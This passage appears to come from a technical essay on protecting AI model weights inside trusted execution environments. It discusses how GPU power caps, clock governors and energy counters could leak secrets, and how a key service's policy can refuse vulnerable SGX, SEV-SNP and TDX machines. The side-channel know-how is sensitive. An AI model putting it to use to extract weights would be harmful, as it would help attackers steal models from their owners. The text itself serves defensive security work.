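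It is unclear who can change a GPU's power cap and clock in confidential mode. NVIDIA could document this and include the cap in the GPU's attestation report, so that the owner of the weights could refuse a GPU with a suspiciously low cap. The cap could still change after attestation unless the GPU also blocked changes until its next restart.

### What RAND and Anthropic require

RAND's two highest security levels are meant to withstand leading state-sponsored groups. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the TEE requirements for these levels cover physical attacks, the weight encryption key and audited code, but not operating points, power limits or energy counters.

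These requirements still have consequences for power. The requirement for protection against physical attacks means little unless it covers the wires to the voltage regulator and the current in the power connectors. The requirement for audited code is less helpful because it applies to what runs inside the TEE, and the governor runs outside. Extending the audit to the governor would catch malicious code but not the throttling leak, which can occur even if the code has no flaws.

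The threat model in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper goes further than these requirements because it leaves the attacker in control of everything outside the TEE. This implies that the attacker sets the clock and the power limit. A design that is secure only if the governor works as intended would therefore fail under this threat model, whether or not the paper mentions governors.

An owner who wants to apply that standard now can set the key service's policy to refuse SGX machines on which undervolting is possible, SEV-SNP machines without frozen energy counters, and TDX machines with a module older than version 1.5.06. The policy can also limit how often the service releases a key, which protects against leaks through the power limit that the service cannot check. No signed report covers the management controller or the rack, so the owner needs a contract with the provider and a right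 to inspect them.

A laboratory that runs its own data centre is in a better position because it chooses the governor, and can use it as a defence against outsiders instead of having to suspect it. Its main concern is then that an intruder might reach the management controllers, which have their own network and should have the same protection as the machines that hold the weights.
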